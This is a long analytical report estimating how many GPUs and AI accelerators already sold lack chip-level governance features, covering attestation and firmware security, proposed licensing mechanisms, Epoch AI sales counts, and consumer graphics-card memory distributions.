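# GPUs Already Sold Without Governance Features: How Many There Are and How Long They Can Run Strong AI Models

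## What makes a GPU ungoverned

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that performs many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video game graphics, but the same arithmetic suits artificial intelligence. Nvidia and its competitors now sell GPUs both as gaming cards and as processors for large datacenters. Researchers have proposed building restrictions into these chips so that, for example, a chip would stop working without a valid licence or would run only AI models that a regulator had approved.

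A rule like that applies to new chips first. If every AI chip sold from January 2028 carried such a restriction, what could the chips sold earlier still do, and for how many years? Answering this takes a lot of counting, and it is easy to miscount if the terms are loosely defined.

### Chips, models and firmware

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculation in datacenters, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. A consumer GPU is a graphics card sold for gaming or desktop use that can also run AI models. The installed base is all the GPUs and other AI chips sold that still work, whoever owns them. Since one chip can be many times faster than another, adding up computing power is often more useful than counting chips. The unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the peak 8-bit operations per second of one H100.

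Training a model means adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, until it performs well, and running it means using the finished parameters to produce answers. A leading training run uses more than 100,000 H100s, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), while a single graphics card can run a small model. O'Gara and colleagues want chip rules to concentrate on the few companies that train at the largest scale, and old gaming cards hardly matter for that purpose. But a rule about which models people may run has to cover much smaller machines.

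Open-weight models make the difference important. Anyone can download such a model's parameters and run it on their own hardware, and the developer has no practical way to take the file back. Once someone has downloaded the model, the chip is one of the few remaining places to enforce a rule.

Whether a chip can enforce anything depends largely on its firmware, the low-level software that starts the device and controls its basic functions. Signed firmware carries a cryptographic signature from the manufacturer. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), Nvidia's Hopper GPUs (which include the H100) and their Blackwell successors check this signature each time they start, using a key that Nvidia fused into the silicon, and load only firmware that Nvidia signed. Hardware then blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset. Many chips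 also have rollback protection, a counter that only goes up and stops an owner from reinstalling an older version.

Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of what it is and what software it runs. In Nvidia's version for datacenter customers, a program on the server collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, and the chip signs them with a certificate that traces back to its hardware. A remote Nvidia service then compares the measurements with reference values from when Nvidia built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

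A pass means that the chip is genuine and nobody has altered its firmware, but it doesn't show which AI model the owner is running. Verifying the workload in detail is much harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an earlier assessment that this is "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", though the techniques are getting closer.

### What a restriction would do

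A chip-level restriction is a feature in a chip's hardware or firmware that limits what the chip will run, where, or for whom. The proposal took its familiar form in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report introduced the concept of "on-chip governance mechanisms" and sketched a hardened security module for every high-performance datacenter chip. The module would check that the firmware was valid and up to date and, where a rule required one, that the chip had a current operating licence. A chip that failed either check would not operate. CNAS meant this mainly for datacenter chips and saw some use for limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs, but only if those cards later came under export controls.

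In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) suggests that the licence could be a small file, signed by a regulator, containing a chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature, records the licence number so that nobody can use the file twice, and counts down the allowance. At zero, it stops until it receives a new licence. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week.

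Clock cycles pass at the same rate whatever the chip is computing, so this design switches the whole chip on or off regardless of which model it is running. Petrie chose this design so that the chip would not have to distinguish one kind of work from another.

Some later proposals come closer to a rule about models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes firmware that permits only approved functions, for instance training only models that an international authority has cleared, and a stricter variant in which a verifier signs off each job before the chip will do it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes "model locking": chips would encrypt a model's parameters during training, so that the model works only in authorised environments. (Locking of this sort would do nothing about parameters that are already public.)

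No rule in force controls, at the chip level, which models may run. The closest bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, concerns the location of exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, which calls for a mechanism to reveal whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. In mid-November the act was still one of three chip-security bills being considered for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

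The engineering is unfinished too. Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and put on-chip metering of computation and built-in off-switches in the "requires R&D" tier, for plausible ideas without working prototypes. The design in Petrie's follow-up, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), would spread thousands of small security blocks across each chip, so only future generations of chips could include it.

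An ungoverned GPU is a working GPU with no chip-level restriction in force. Where AI models are concerned, every installed GPU is currently ungoverned.

### Three classes of existing chip

Ungoverned chips differ in how much a later rule could govern them. Some have no security hardware that a rule could use. Others have suitable but unused features that a firmware update might activate. Some already send data about themselves to their owner or to Nvidia. Nvidia's products divide roughly as follows.

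| Nvidia hardware | Support for attestation | Class |
|---|---|---|
| GeForce gaming cards | None listed | No usable security hardware |
| DGX Spark desktop machine | No confidential computing | No usable security hardware |
| Ampere datacenter cards (A100, A40, A30 and others) | Proof of concept only | No usable security hardware, with reservations |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes | Dormant features; some already report |
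| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Yes | Dormant features |
| Blackwell datacenter chips such as the B200 | Yes | Dormant features; some already report |
| Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell | Yes | Dormant features; some already report |

Consumer cards are in the first class because Nvidia does not list them as supporting confidential computing, a mode that relies on attestation and protects a customer's code and data while the chip processes them. Nvidia's list is weaker evidence than a circuit diagram would be. *Supported Platforms* lists the H100, the H200, the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition as able to run protected software containers this way, but no GeForce cards. A recent chip design does not guarantee the feature. The DGX Spark, a desktop machine, has a Blackwell GPU but does not support confidential computing, according to a reply in the Nvidia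 developer forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*.

Lists like this can change, though. Nvidia added the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition through a software release paired with a particular firmware version, so a card may have features that its maker has not enabled. Nvidia can also restrict gaming cards, as it did in 2021 when it limited how well some of them could mine cryptocurrency. "No usable security hardware" is best read as meaning only that, on Nvidia's published terms, an outside authority cannot use anything on these cards to check what firmware they run.

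Ampere, the datacenter generation before Hopper, is hard to classify. During a shortage of a separate security chip called the CEC, Nvidia sold the A100 80GB PCIe, A40, A30, A16, A10 and A2 both with and without it, and buyers could tell the two versions apart by part number. The versions without the CEC still check their firmware at startup, using a root of trust inside the GPU. But Ampere lacks a finished way to prove the result to anyone else. A 2024 reply in the Nvidia forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* described Ampere's attestation protocol as a proof of concept and said that support was "effectively just Hopper" at the time. Petrie ranks attestation as only moderately important, behind signed firmware, rollback protection and secure memory. Under that ranking, many Ampere cards would move up a class.

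Hopper is the clearest example of dormant features. Petrie quotes Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100, which lists code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation. The startup checks are always present, but none of the confidential-computing features is active in the H100's standard mode, which Nvidia calls "CC-Off". Blackwell has the same abilities, and Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same procedure for attesting a single chip of either generation.

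Nvidia built these features to protect customers, mainly so that a company renting a GPU could keep its data and models hidden from the server's owner. A regulator would be using them for a different purpose. How well a retrofit (a restriction added to a chip after sale) would hold up is a separate question.

Whether a GPU belongs to the third class depends on its owner. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service is free to datacenter customers, who install a program that sends readings on power, temperature, errors and use to Nvidia's cloud. The service supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, with integrity checks daily or on demand. Two identical B200s can therefore fall into different classes if only one of their operators has signed up.

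None of this restricts what a GPU can do. When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, it said the program was optional, read-only and unable to change how a GPU operates, and that Nvidia GPUs contain no kill switches. A B200 that passes its integrity check can still run any model its owner loads. It stays ungoverned until some rule makes use of the check, for example by cutting off chips that fail it or by requiring firmware that limits what they run.

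### Coverage share and ungoverned remainder

Once a rule exists, there are two ways to measure its progress, and one measure can improve while the other worsens. The coverage share is the percentage of relevant working compute that carries the restriction, or G / (G + U), where G is the restricted compute and U is the unrestricted compute. The ungoverned remainder is U, the absolute amount of unrestricted compute.

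In a hypothetical case, the world has 10 million H100e of working chips on the day a rule begins, all unrestricted. Every chip sold afterwards carries the restriction, sales are booming, and, for simplicity, no old chip breaks.

| Years after the rule begins | Restricted compute (million H100e) | Ungoverned remainder (million H100e) | Coverage share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
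| 2 | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 90% |

After three years the rule covers 90% of all compute because the total has grown tenfold. The old chips, which the rule doesn't cover, can still do everything they could do on the first day.

If sales are slow instead and half the old chips wear out, after three years there are 5 million H100e with the restriction and 5 million without. Coverage is only 50%, but there is half as much ungoverned compute as in the case where sales boomed.

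Sales of new GPUs with governance features raise the share of GPUs that have them, but reduce the number without them only if they lead owners to scrap old chips to make room or save electricity. Otherwise, that number falls only as chips fail or someone manages to retrofit them.

The share of chips covered by the rule is a useful measure if the danger grows with a group's share of the world's computing power. But if a few thousand chips are enough to cause the harm, the number left uncovered matters more, because covering 90% gives little protection while millions remain outside the rule.

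### The fixed bar and the moving bar

Both measures count only *relevant* compute, which can be defined by a fixed or a moving bar. Under a fixed bar, a GPU is relevant if it can run a model as good as the best open-weight model on the day the rule begins. Under a moving bar, a GPU counts in each later year only if it can run that year's best open-weight model.

Suppose again that the rule begins in January 2028, and that the best open-weight model of that month needs 200 gigabytes of memory (these figures are also invented). A gaming card with 32 gigabytes fails the test. By 2032, developers may have fit the same ability into a model that needs only 25 gigabytes, so the same card would pass. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) made a similar point about developing models, which is that a given dangerous capability takes less and less hardware as chips and algorithms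 improve. Under a fixed bar, the ungoverned remainder can therefore grow even after the last unrestricted chip is sold.

Under a moving bar, the number of GPUs that count tends to shrink, provided that the best models keep getting larger. If the leading open-weight model of 2032 needs 800 gigabytes, a server that ran the 2028 leader comfortably may no longer count, even though it works as well as ever and may still meet the fixed bar. The moving bar is useful for judging who can keep up with the best models available, while the fixed bar is better when the concern is something specific that a 2028 model could help a person do, since that danger remains when better models appear.

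## Counting the datacenter chips already sold

Under either bar, the estimate starts with the number of chips already sold. Chipmakers rarely publish that number, but they do publish revenue, so analysts can estimate unit sales from revenue and approximate prices. The main public count is *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It covers accelerators but not gaming cards, which need a separate count.

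### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its datacenter revenue every quarter, with separate figures for computing and networking. Epoch AI estimates chip sales from the computing revenue, as described in its *Methodology*. It removes a few percent for software and cloud services, then splits the rest among Nvidia's chip models, mostly using what executives tell investors about the mix. It divides each model's revenue by its average price to get the number of chips, then multiplies that by the chip's speed relative to an H100 to get H100e. Finally, it adds up the quarters to get the total.

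In the quarter ending January 2025, for example, Nvidia had about $11 billion in revenue from its Blackwell generation. At an average price of about $37,000, that comes to roughly 300,000 chips. Each chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so they add around 750,000 H100e.

Most quarters are a mixture of models. Epoch AI has these estimates for Nvidia's sales from July to September 2025:

| Chip | Revenue ($ billion) | Typical price | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
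|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 3.2 | $25,000 | 127,000 | 1.00 | 127,000 |
| H20 (a slower chip for China) | 0.2 | $12,000 | 17,000 | 0.15 | 3,000 |
| B200 | 12.8 | $37,000 | 347,000 | 2.53 | 877,000 |
| B300 | 23.3 | $43,000 | 541,000 | 2.53 | 1,367,000 |
| All four | 39.5 | | 1.03 million | | 2.37 million |

The revenue for each model is itself an estimate, because Nvidia doesn't regularly break down its sales by model. Nvidia's financial quarters end about a month after the calendar ones, so Epoch has to spread the sales across calendar quarters.

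Prices are also uncertain, because large customers negotiate their own. Epoch thinks a B300 cost between $38,000 and $49,000. The $23.3 billion in the table would buy 612,000 chips at the lower price and 475,000 at the higher one. Epoch's 90% interval for that quarter's B300 sales (the range it thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true number) is only slightly wider, at 461,000 to 638,000. The B300 is one of the better-documented chips, and most intervals in the database are wider, spanning roughly a factor of two.

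Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers, so part of its computing revenue comes from other components. Dividing all of that revenue by the price of a bare chip would overestimate the number of chips. Epoch allows for this by using wider price ranges and, for the H100, slightly higher prices.

Nvidia has disclosed enough to test the result. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so the second figure amounts to 3 million GPUs. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

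The two chip counts are within 3% of each other, but Epoch's model has too few of the faster chips. Huang's figures come to 11.6 million H100e and Epoch's to 10.7 million, so Epoch may be undercounting Nvidia's compute by about 8%. The gap would be smaller if some of the missing chips were B100s, which are slower and cheaper than other Blackwell chips.

### The total and how fast it is growing

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put the world's total at more than 15 million H100e, but its Nvidia figures ran only to October 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) included the rest of the year and put the total at about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the number of physical chips was also about 20 million, because many chips slower than the H100 offset the faster Blackwells.

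The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Total capacity, meaning all the compute sold so far, grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The 4.6 in the title is the growth in capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and connections between chips as well as the raw arithmetic that H100e measures. An older Epoch figure of 3.3-fold a year goes back to 2022, so it includes the rush for chips that followed ChatGPT.

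Sales and total capacity are growing at similar rates now, but total capacity would keep growing even if sales levelled off. For example, if the industry sold 10 million H100e every quarter for a year, sales growth would be zero, but a total of 50 million H100e at the start of the year would rise to 90 million by the end.

Together the two rates give an estimate for late 2026:

1. By the middle of 2025, the industry had sold about 12 million H100e.
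2. Growth of 2.6-fold takes the total to about 31 million by mid-2026.
3. In the second half of 2025 the industry sold about 4 million H100e a quarter. At 2.5 times that rate, it would sell 10 million a quarter in the second half of 2026, or 20 million in all.
4. The total at the end of December 2026 is then about 51 million H100e.

More simply, multiplying the 20 million from the end of 2025 by 2.6 gives 52 million. Chips sold in 2026 probably average about 2.4 H100e each, so 51 million H100e would be roughly 33 million physical chips.

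A reasonable range for capacity is 40 to 65 million H100e. In May 2026 Epoch expected capacity to grow two- to threefold over the year, which would mean 40 to 60 million, and the starting figure could be off by 10% or 15%. Recent sales make the low end seem less likely. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. Nvidia's sales are harder to predict because its next generation of chips, Rubin, had brought in no revenue by the end of July.

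Datacenter capacity gives a rough check on the sales estimate. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that the roughly 60 largest sites had a capacity of about 12 million H100e in July 2026, around 27% of the compute deployed worldwide. That implies a worldwide total of about 44 million H100e, well above the 31 million estimated from sales for mid-2026. But the 12 million includes sites still under construction, which inflates the total.

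At the current rate, each year of sales adds about 1.6 times as much compute as the total at the start of that year. If a rule for new chips started at the end of 2027 instead of the end of 2026, it would leave more than twice as much compute ungoverned on its first day.

### Makers and generations

Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of the compute but only half of the chips. Epoch has to count the other makers' chips in different ways, some of which are much less reliable.

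| Maker | Main evidence | H100e sold by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported revenue and estimated prices | About 13 million |
| Google | Payments to its supplier Broadcom, and estimated prices | Almost 4 million |
| AMD | Partly disclosed revenue and estimated prices | About 1 million (to September) |
| Amazon | Amazon's own figure for its Trainium2 chip | About 0.9 million |
| Huawei | Outside analysts' shipment estimates | About 0.7 million |
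| Cambricon, a Chinese designer | Annual report | Under 0.1 million |

Google's TPUs had no market price in this period because Google designed them for its own datacenters and bought them from Broadcom. Epoch therefore estimates what each model costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit, which it puts at around 60% of the selling price. This gives a price of about $4,100 a chip for the TPU v6e, the main model of 2025. Google probably paid Broadcom around $12 billion for TPUs that year.

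Estimates like these can change a lot. Epoch first estimated that there were about 2.5 million Amazon Trainium2 chips, based partly on satellite images of datacenters. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that it lowered this estimate after Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million. Two months earlier, Epoch had raised its estimate of TPU compute by 36%, mainly because experts said that Google switches to new TPU models faster than Epoch had assumed. Each revision changed the world total by up to about a million H100e.

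Huawei's numbers are also in dispute. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Huawei Ascend chips for 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Epoch favors the SemiAnalysis estimate because the work behind it is more detailed. If the lower figure is right, the world total would be about 2% smaller.

From 2022 to October 2025, Blackwell chips made up 56% of the datacenter compute Nvidia sold, Hopper chips 41% and Ampere chips 3%. (Ampere made up 11% of the physical chips.) So about 97% of this compute is in the two generations with dormant security features that a retrofit could use, if the versions Nvidia made for China kept them. Those features don't help retrofit the third of the world's compute that is in chips other companies designed.

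### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates ownership by assigning custom chips such as TPUs to the companies that designed them and dividing Nvidia's sales among its customers. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its datacenter revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership combines such statements with analysts' reports and the customers' spending. For 2025, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's datacenter sales to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, and about 9% each to Amazon and Google.

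Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google alone at about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

Because ownership is this concentrated, a regulator that wanted new firmware on existing chips could reach most of the world's compute by dealing with five large American companies. To reach the rest, it would also have to deal with smaller cloud companies, AI developers, Chinese firms and a large group of owners that Epoch doesn't break down.

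If the shares have not changed, the five companies will own about 36 million H100e at the end of 2026 and everyone else about 15 million. Those 15 million would be three-quarters as much compute as the world had bought by the end of 2025. Even if governance covered most of the largest owners' chips, a large amount of compute could therefore remain ungoverned.

The five companies' share may also have fallen. For the quarter ending January 2026, Nvidia said that they accounted for slightly over half of its datacenter revenue and that its other customers were growing faster. Broadcom also planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers, such as the AI developer Anthropic, in 2026.

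Location also matters, because a government can most easily enforce a rule on chips within its own borders. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The 10% covers chips in China, whoever owns them, so it can differ from the 5% that Chinese companies own.

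### What the count misses

These are the main gaps, with their possible effect on a total of about 50 million H100e.

| Gap | Possible effect on the total |
|---|---|
| Makers that Epoch doesn't track | Adds up to about 5 million |
| Sales before Epoch's data begin | Adds less than 1 million |
| Chips delivered but not yet running | Takes 10 to 20 million off the compute in operation, but nothing off the compute sold |
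| Chips retired since they were sold | Probably subtracts less than 2 million |

Epoch thinks the chipmakers it leaves out account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Intel aimed to sell at least 200,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025 but probably fell short. On paper, each Gaudi 3 is roughly equal to an H100. Microsoft and startups such as Cerebras and Groq also make AI chips, but there is little public information about how many.

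Epoch also counts only Nvidia's main datacenter models and sets the rest to zero, including the L40 and smaller Ampere cards such as the A40, A30 and A10. Nvidia's accounts still include the revenue from these cards, so Epoch's model attributes it to H100s or other flagship chips. The count therefore understates the number of chips more than their total computing power, which matters mainly for a rule about running AI models.

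The data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for most other makers. Nvidia's A100 came out in 2020, so the count misses its first year and a half of sales. In 2022 Nvidia sold about 700,000 A100s, equal to 220,000 H100e. Even if it had sold as many in both 2020 and 2021, those chips would add less than 500,000 H100e. An older Epoch AI series, in which the total computing power of Nvidia chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019, also suggests that early sales are a small share of today's total.

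Installation delays affect the count of running chips the most. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not start work for months. Epoch estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, 16 million were running at that point if the delay is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two. The same delays would leave about 41 million or 31 million running at the end of 2026.

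For a rule about new chips, though, the number sold is the more useful figure, because a GPU in a warehouse is also ungoverned and will be running soon. The count excludes chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold, which could add to the number of ungoverned chips if the rule lets Nvidia sell its old stock.

Epoch doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. It assumes a datacenter GPU typically lasts three to six years, and sales have grown so fast that few chips are that old. The chips in its database from 2022 and 2023 total about 1.6 million H100e, so even if owners had scrapped all of them, the total at the end of 2026 would be only about 3% lower.

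## Counting consumer and workstation graphics cards

Gaming cards, which Epoch AI's count leaves out, outnumber datacenter chips several times over, but most have too little memory to run a strong language model. A model runs well only if its parameters fit in the card's own memory, since fetching them from the computer's main memory is much slower. A card's speed mostly affects how long the user waits for an answer. A 24-gigabyte card can hold a compressed model of about 30 billion parameters. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one top gaming card were only 6 to 12 months behind the frontier.

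Two kinds of data help estimate how many such cards exist. Jon Peddie Research, an analyst firm, reports how many graphics cards manufacturers ship each quarter. Valve, which runs the Steam game store, surveys its users' computers every month and publishes the share with each amount of graphics memory.

### Cards sold since 2022

Jon Peddie Research counts "add-in boards", the graphics cards that plug into a desktop computer. The count leaves out laptop GPUs and graphics built into a processor.

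| Period | Cards shipped (million) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | About 70 | Rough average of 8 to 9 million a quarter |
| 2024 | About 35 | 26.3 million in the first three quarters |
| 2025 | 45 | Full-year figure |
| 2026 | About 47 | 35.5 million in the first three quarters |
| Total | About 197 | |

The last two rows of the table are the most reliable. *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) reports 44.8 million cards for 2025 and 11.2 million for the third quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* reports 24.3 million for the first half of 2026. The table also includes an assumed figure of about 11 million for the current quarter.

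The figure for 2022 and 2023 is the least reliable. Manufacturers shipped 13.4 million cards in the first quarter of 2022, but sales then fell sharply. TechPowerUp reported sales of 9.5 million cards for the second quarter of 2024, with Nvidia's up 62% from a year earlier and AMD's up 3%. Those growth rates imply sales of only about 6.3 million in the second quarter of 2023.

Five years is a plausible service life for a gaming card. Some cards sold since 2022 have already failed, but many older ones still work. The RTX 3060, which Nvidia released in early 2021, was the second most common card on Steam in November 2026. A reasonable estimate of the number of working cards is 170 to 200 million.

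Jon Peddie Research's own forecasts roughly agree. *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* projected 193 million cards in use by 2030, or a little under five years of sales, with shipments falling 2.5% a year. But these forecasts change a lot. *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024) projected 119 million cards in use by 2028, and nine months later *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25* (2025) projected 163 million by the same year.

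### How much memory they have

The latest Steam survey, for November 2026, looks very different from the one a month before.

| Graphics memory | October 2026 (approximate) | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 27% | 35.0% |
| 12 GB | 13% | 20.8% |
| 16 GB | 26% | 17.1% |
| 24 GB | Not known | 2.3% |

The November figures come from HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). The October figures are those minus the monthly changes reported in TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026). Valve's separate list of card models barely changed, so gamers did not replace a tenth of their cards in a month. TechPowerUp suspects an error in how Steam reads memory.

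Steam has misreported some graphics memory before. According to TweakTown's *Valve updates Steam to fix incorrect GPU data*, Valve admitted this early in 2026 and changed the software to report the graphics device with the most memory in each computer. That fix may have caused a new problem. Many computers have both a graphics card and a basic graphics unit in the processor, and the basic unit borrows main memory. If Steam counted borrowed memory, a laptop with an 8 GB card could show up as having 16 GB.

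Sales data also support the November figures. Only 6.8% of Steam users had 16 GB cards in August 2025 (TechRadar, 2026), but the survey put the share at 25.9% by July 2026. Manufacturers shipped about 48 million cards over roughly that period, around a quarter of all working cards. About three-quarters of those new cards would have needed 16 GB to produce such a rise, yet many of the best-selling models have 8 or 12 GB. The rise from 6.8% to 17.1% by November would require only about a third of new cards to have 16 GB, which is much more plausible. HotHardware also thought the July figure was probably a quirk of the survey.

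The survey has no usable figure for systems with 32 GB of graphics memory. In July about a tenth of systems appeared to have more than 16 GB, and Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026) noted a rise in systems with 64 GB, far more than an ordinary gaming card has. The survey's list of card models is more helpful. Nvidia's RTX 5090 is the main gaming card with 32 GB, and one of Valve's monthly tables puts its share below 1%.

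Even with correct memory readings, Steam's survey is an imperfect sample of card owners, because users choose whether to take part and the mix of participants changes from month to month. Valve's September table showed the RTX 5070 in 5.86% of systems, up 2.3 points from August, but its share fell back to about 3.6% in October. TechPowerUp linked the September result to a surge in Chinese-speaking users.

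Other biases affect the high-memory cards more directly:

- The survey misses most workstations and cards that people use only for AI. Those owners are more likely than gamers to want 24 GB or more, so the survey probably understates the share of high-memory cards.
- It also misses many machines in internet cafes. These mostly need ordinary gaming cards, so leaving them out has the opposite effect.
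- Its percentages include laptops and computers with no separate graphics card, while the shipment figures cover only desktop cards. This makes the share of desktop cards with 24 GB look too low.

Laptop chips account for about a fifth of the combined share of the ten most common GPUs in *8月Steam硬件调查* (吕, 2026), which is enough to correct for. Desktop cards are probably in about two-thirds of surveyed systems, allowing for laptops and for computers with only built-in graphics.

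### How many have at least 24 gigabytes

The low and high estimates differ in how they treat the survey:

1. The low estimate takes Steam's 2.3% at face value and applies it to 170 million working cards, which gives 3.9 million.
2. The high estimate adds a full percentage point for the RTX 5090, making 3.3%. If all these cards are in the two-thirds of systems with desktop cards, they make up 5% of desktop cards. Out of 200 million, that is 10 million.

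The range is therefore about 4 to 10 million cards, with 7 million as a reasonable middle figure. The same method gives much larger numbers for lower memory limits.

| Memory | Share of Steam systems | Estimated desktop cards |
|---|---|---|
| 12 GB or more | 40–41% | 70–120 million |
| 16 GB or more | 19–20% | 33–60 million |
| 24 GB or more | 2.3–3.3% | 4–10 million |
| 32 GB or more | Below 1% | Up to 3 million |

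The upper ends for 12 and 16 GB are probably too high because some laptops have that much graphics memory too.

The step from 24 to 16 GB of memory matters most for a rule about AI models. If developers fit the same ability into a model two-thirds the size, the number of cards that can run it rises from about 7 million to several tens of millions. Some owners also split a model across two or more cards, so counting only cards with at least 24 GB misses some computers that could run a model needing that much memory.

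### Comparison with the datacenter stock

Nvidia's main gaming cards with 24 GB or more of memory are the RTX 3090, equal to about 0.14 H100e, the RTX 4090, at 0.33, and the RTX 5090, at 0.42, based on Nvidia's published specifications for 8-bit arithmetic. An average of 0.3 H100e per card is reasonable, though perhaps high, because AMD's 24 GB cards are slower at 8-bit arithmetic.

| | Gaming cards with at least 24 GB | Datacenter chips, end of 2026 |
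|---|---|---|
| Number | 4–10 million | About 33 million |
| Computing power | 1–3 million H100e | About 51 million H100e |
| Memory | 0.1–0.26 billion GB | 4–6 billion GB |

The datacenter memory figure is a rough estimate based on 80 to 114 GB per H100e. An H100 has 80 GB, and 114 GB is the memory of a B300 divided by its speed in H100e.

High-memory gaming cards therefore have around 4% of the computing power and memory of the datacenter stock. Including every gaming card would raise the computing power considerably. An RTX 3060 is only about 0.05 H100e, but 185 million cards averaging 0.05 to 0.08 H100e would total 9 to 15 million H100e. Most of that computing power is in low-memory cards spread across homes with slow connections, so their owners can't easily combine it for one large model.

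### Professional cards

Professional workstation cards don't clearly belong to either count. Engineers, film studios and researchers buy them for design and rendering, and many of these cards have more memory than any gaming card. Nvidia's RTX 6000 Ada has 48 GB, and its successor, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, has 96 GB.

Public shipment figures for workstation cards are scarce, and Jon Peddie Research's total may already include some of them. A million 48 GB cards would hold 48 million GB, roughly a quarter of the memory in 7 million high-memory gaming cards. A million 96 GB cards would hold more than half as much memory as those gaming cards and, at about 0.5 H100e each, would add 500,000 H100e. A few hundred thousand 96 GB cards would hardly change the total compute, but each could run a model too large for any single gaming card.

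Rules could easily miss these cards or classify them inconsistently. Nvidia sells the RTX PRO 6000 in workstation and server versions with the same amount of memory. If a rule covered only datacenter products, buyers could get much the same chip by ordering the workstation version.

The shipment figures also leave out desktop machines such as the DGX Spark, which can hold large models without an add-in card because their processor and GPU share one large pool of memory.

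### The memory shortage

The memory in AI datacenters and gaming cards comes from the same factories. As AI companies bought more memory in 2025 and 2026, it became scarce and expensive, which affected gaming cards in two stages.

Shipments rose at first, from 20.8 million cards in the first half of 2025 to 24.3 million in the first half of 2026. The second quarter was the best since early 2022, even though sales of desktop processors were falling. Peddie attributes this to gamers hurrying to buy before prices went higher, partly because of the war in Iran.

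Shipments then fell by 9.9% in the third quarter of 2026, when they normally rise by about 14% as shops and PC makers prepare for the holidays. Peddie blames memory and component costs, along with the earlier rush, which had used up some of the demand. The firm now expects shipments to fall to 33.6 million in 2028, a quarter below 2025.

Gamers are keeping old cards for longer. *The RTX 5070 is now the most popular GPU on Steam* (Murtaza, 2026) reported that the RTX 5070 was selling far above its $550 list price. The five-year-old RTX 3060 was still the most common card in October. *Why is the NVIDIA RTX 3060 still the most popular GPU* (James, 2026) attributes this to the price and scarcity of newer cards. Nvidia even put the 12 GB version of the RTX 3060 back on sale in 2026, according to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026), so some newly sold cards have a five-year-old design.

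The shortage may also slow the growth of memory on each card. According to Peddie's *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (2026), manufacturers may keep memory sizes the same for longer or raise prices to cover the cost. If so, fewer new cards will reach 24 GB than past trends suggest, but owners will have more reason to keep or resell the ones that already do.

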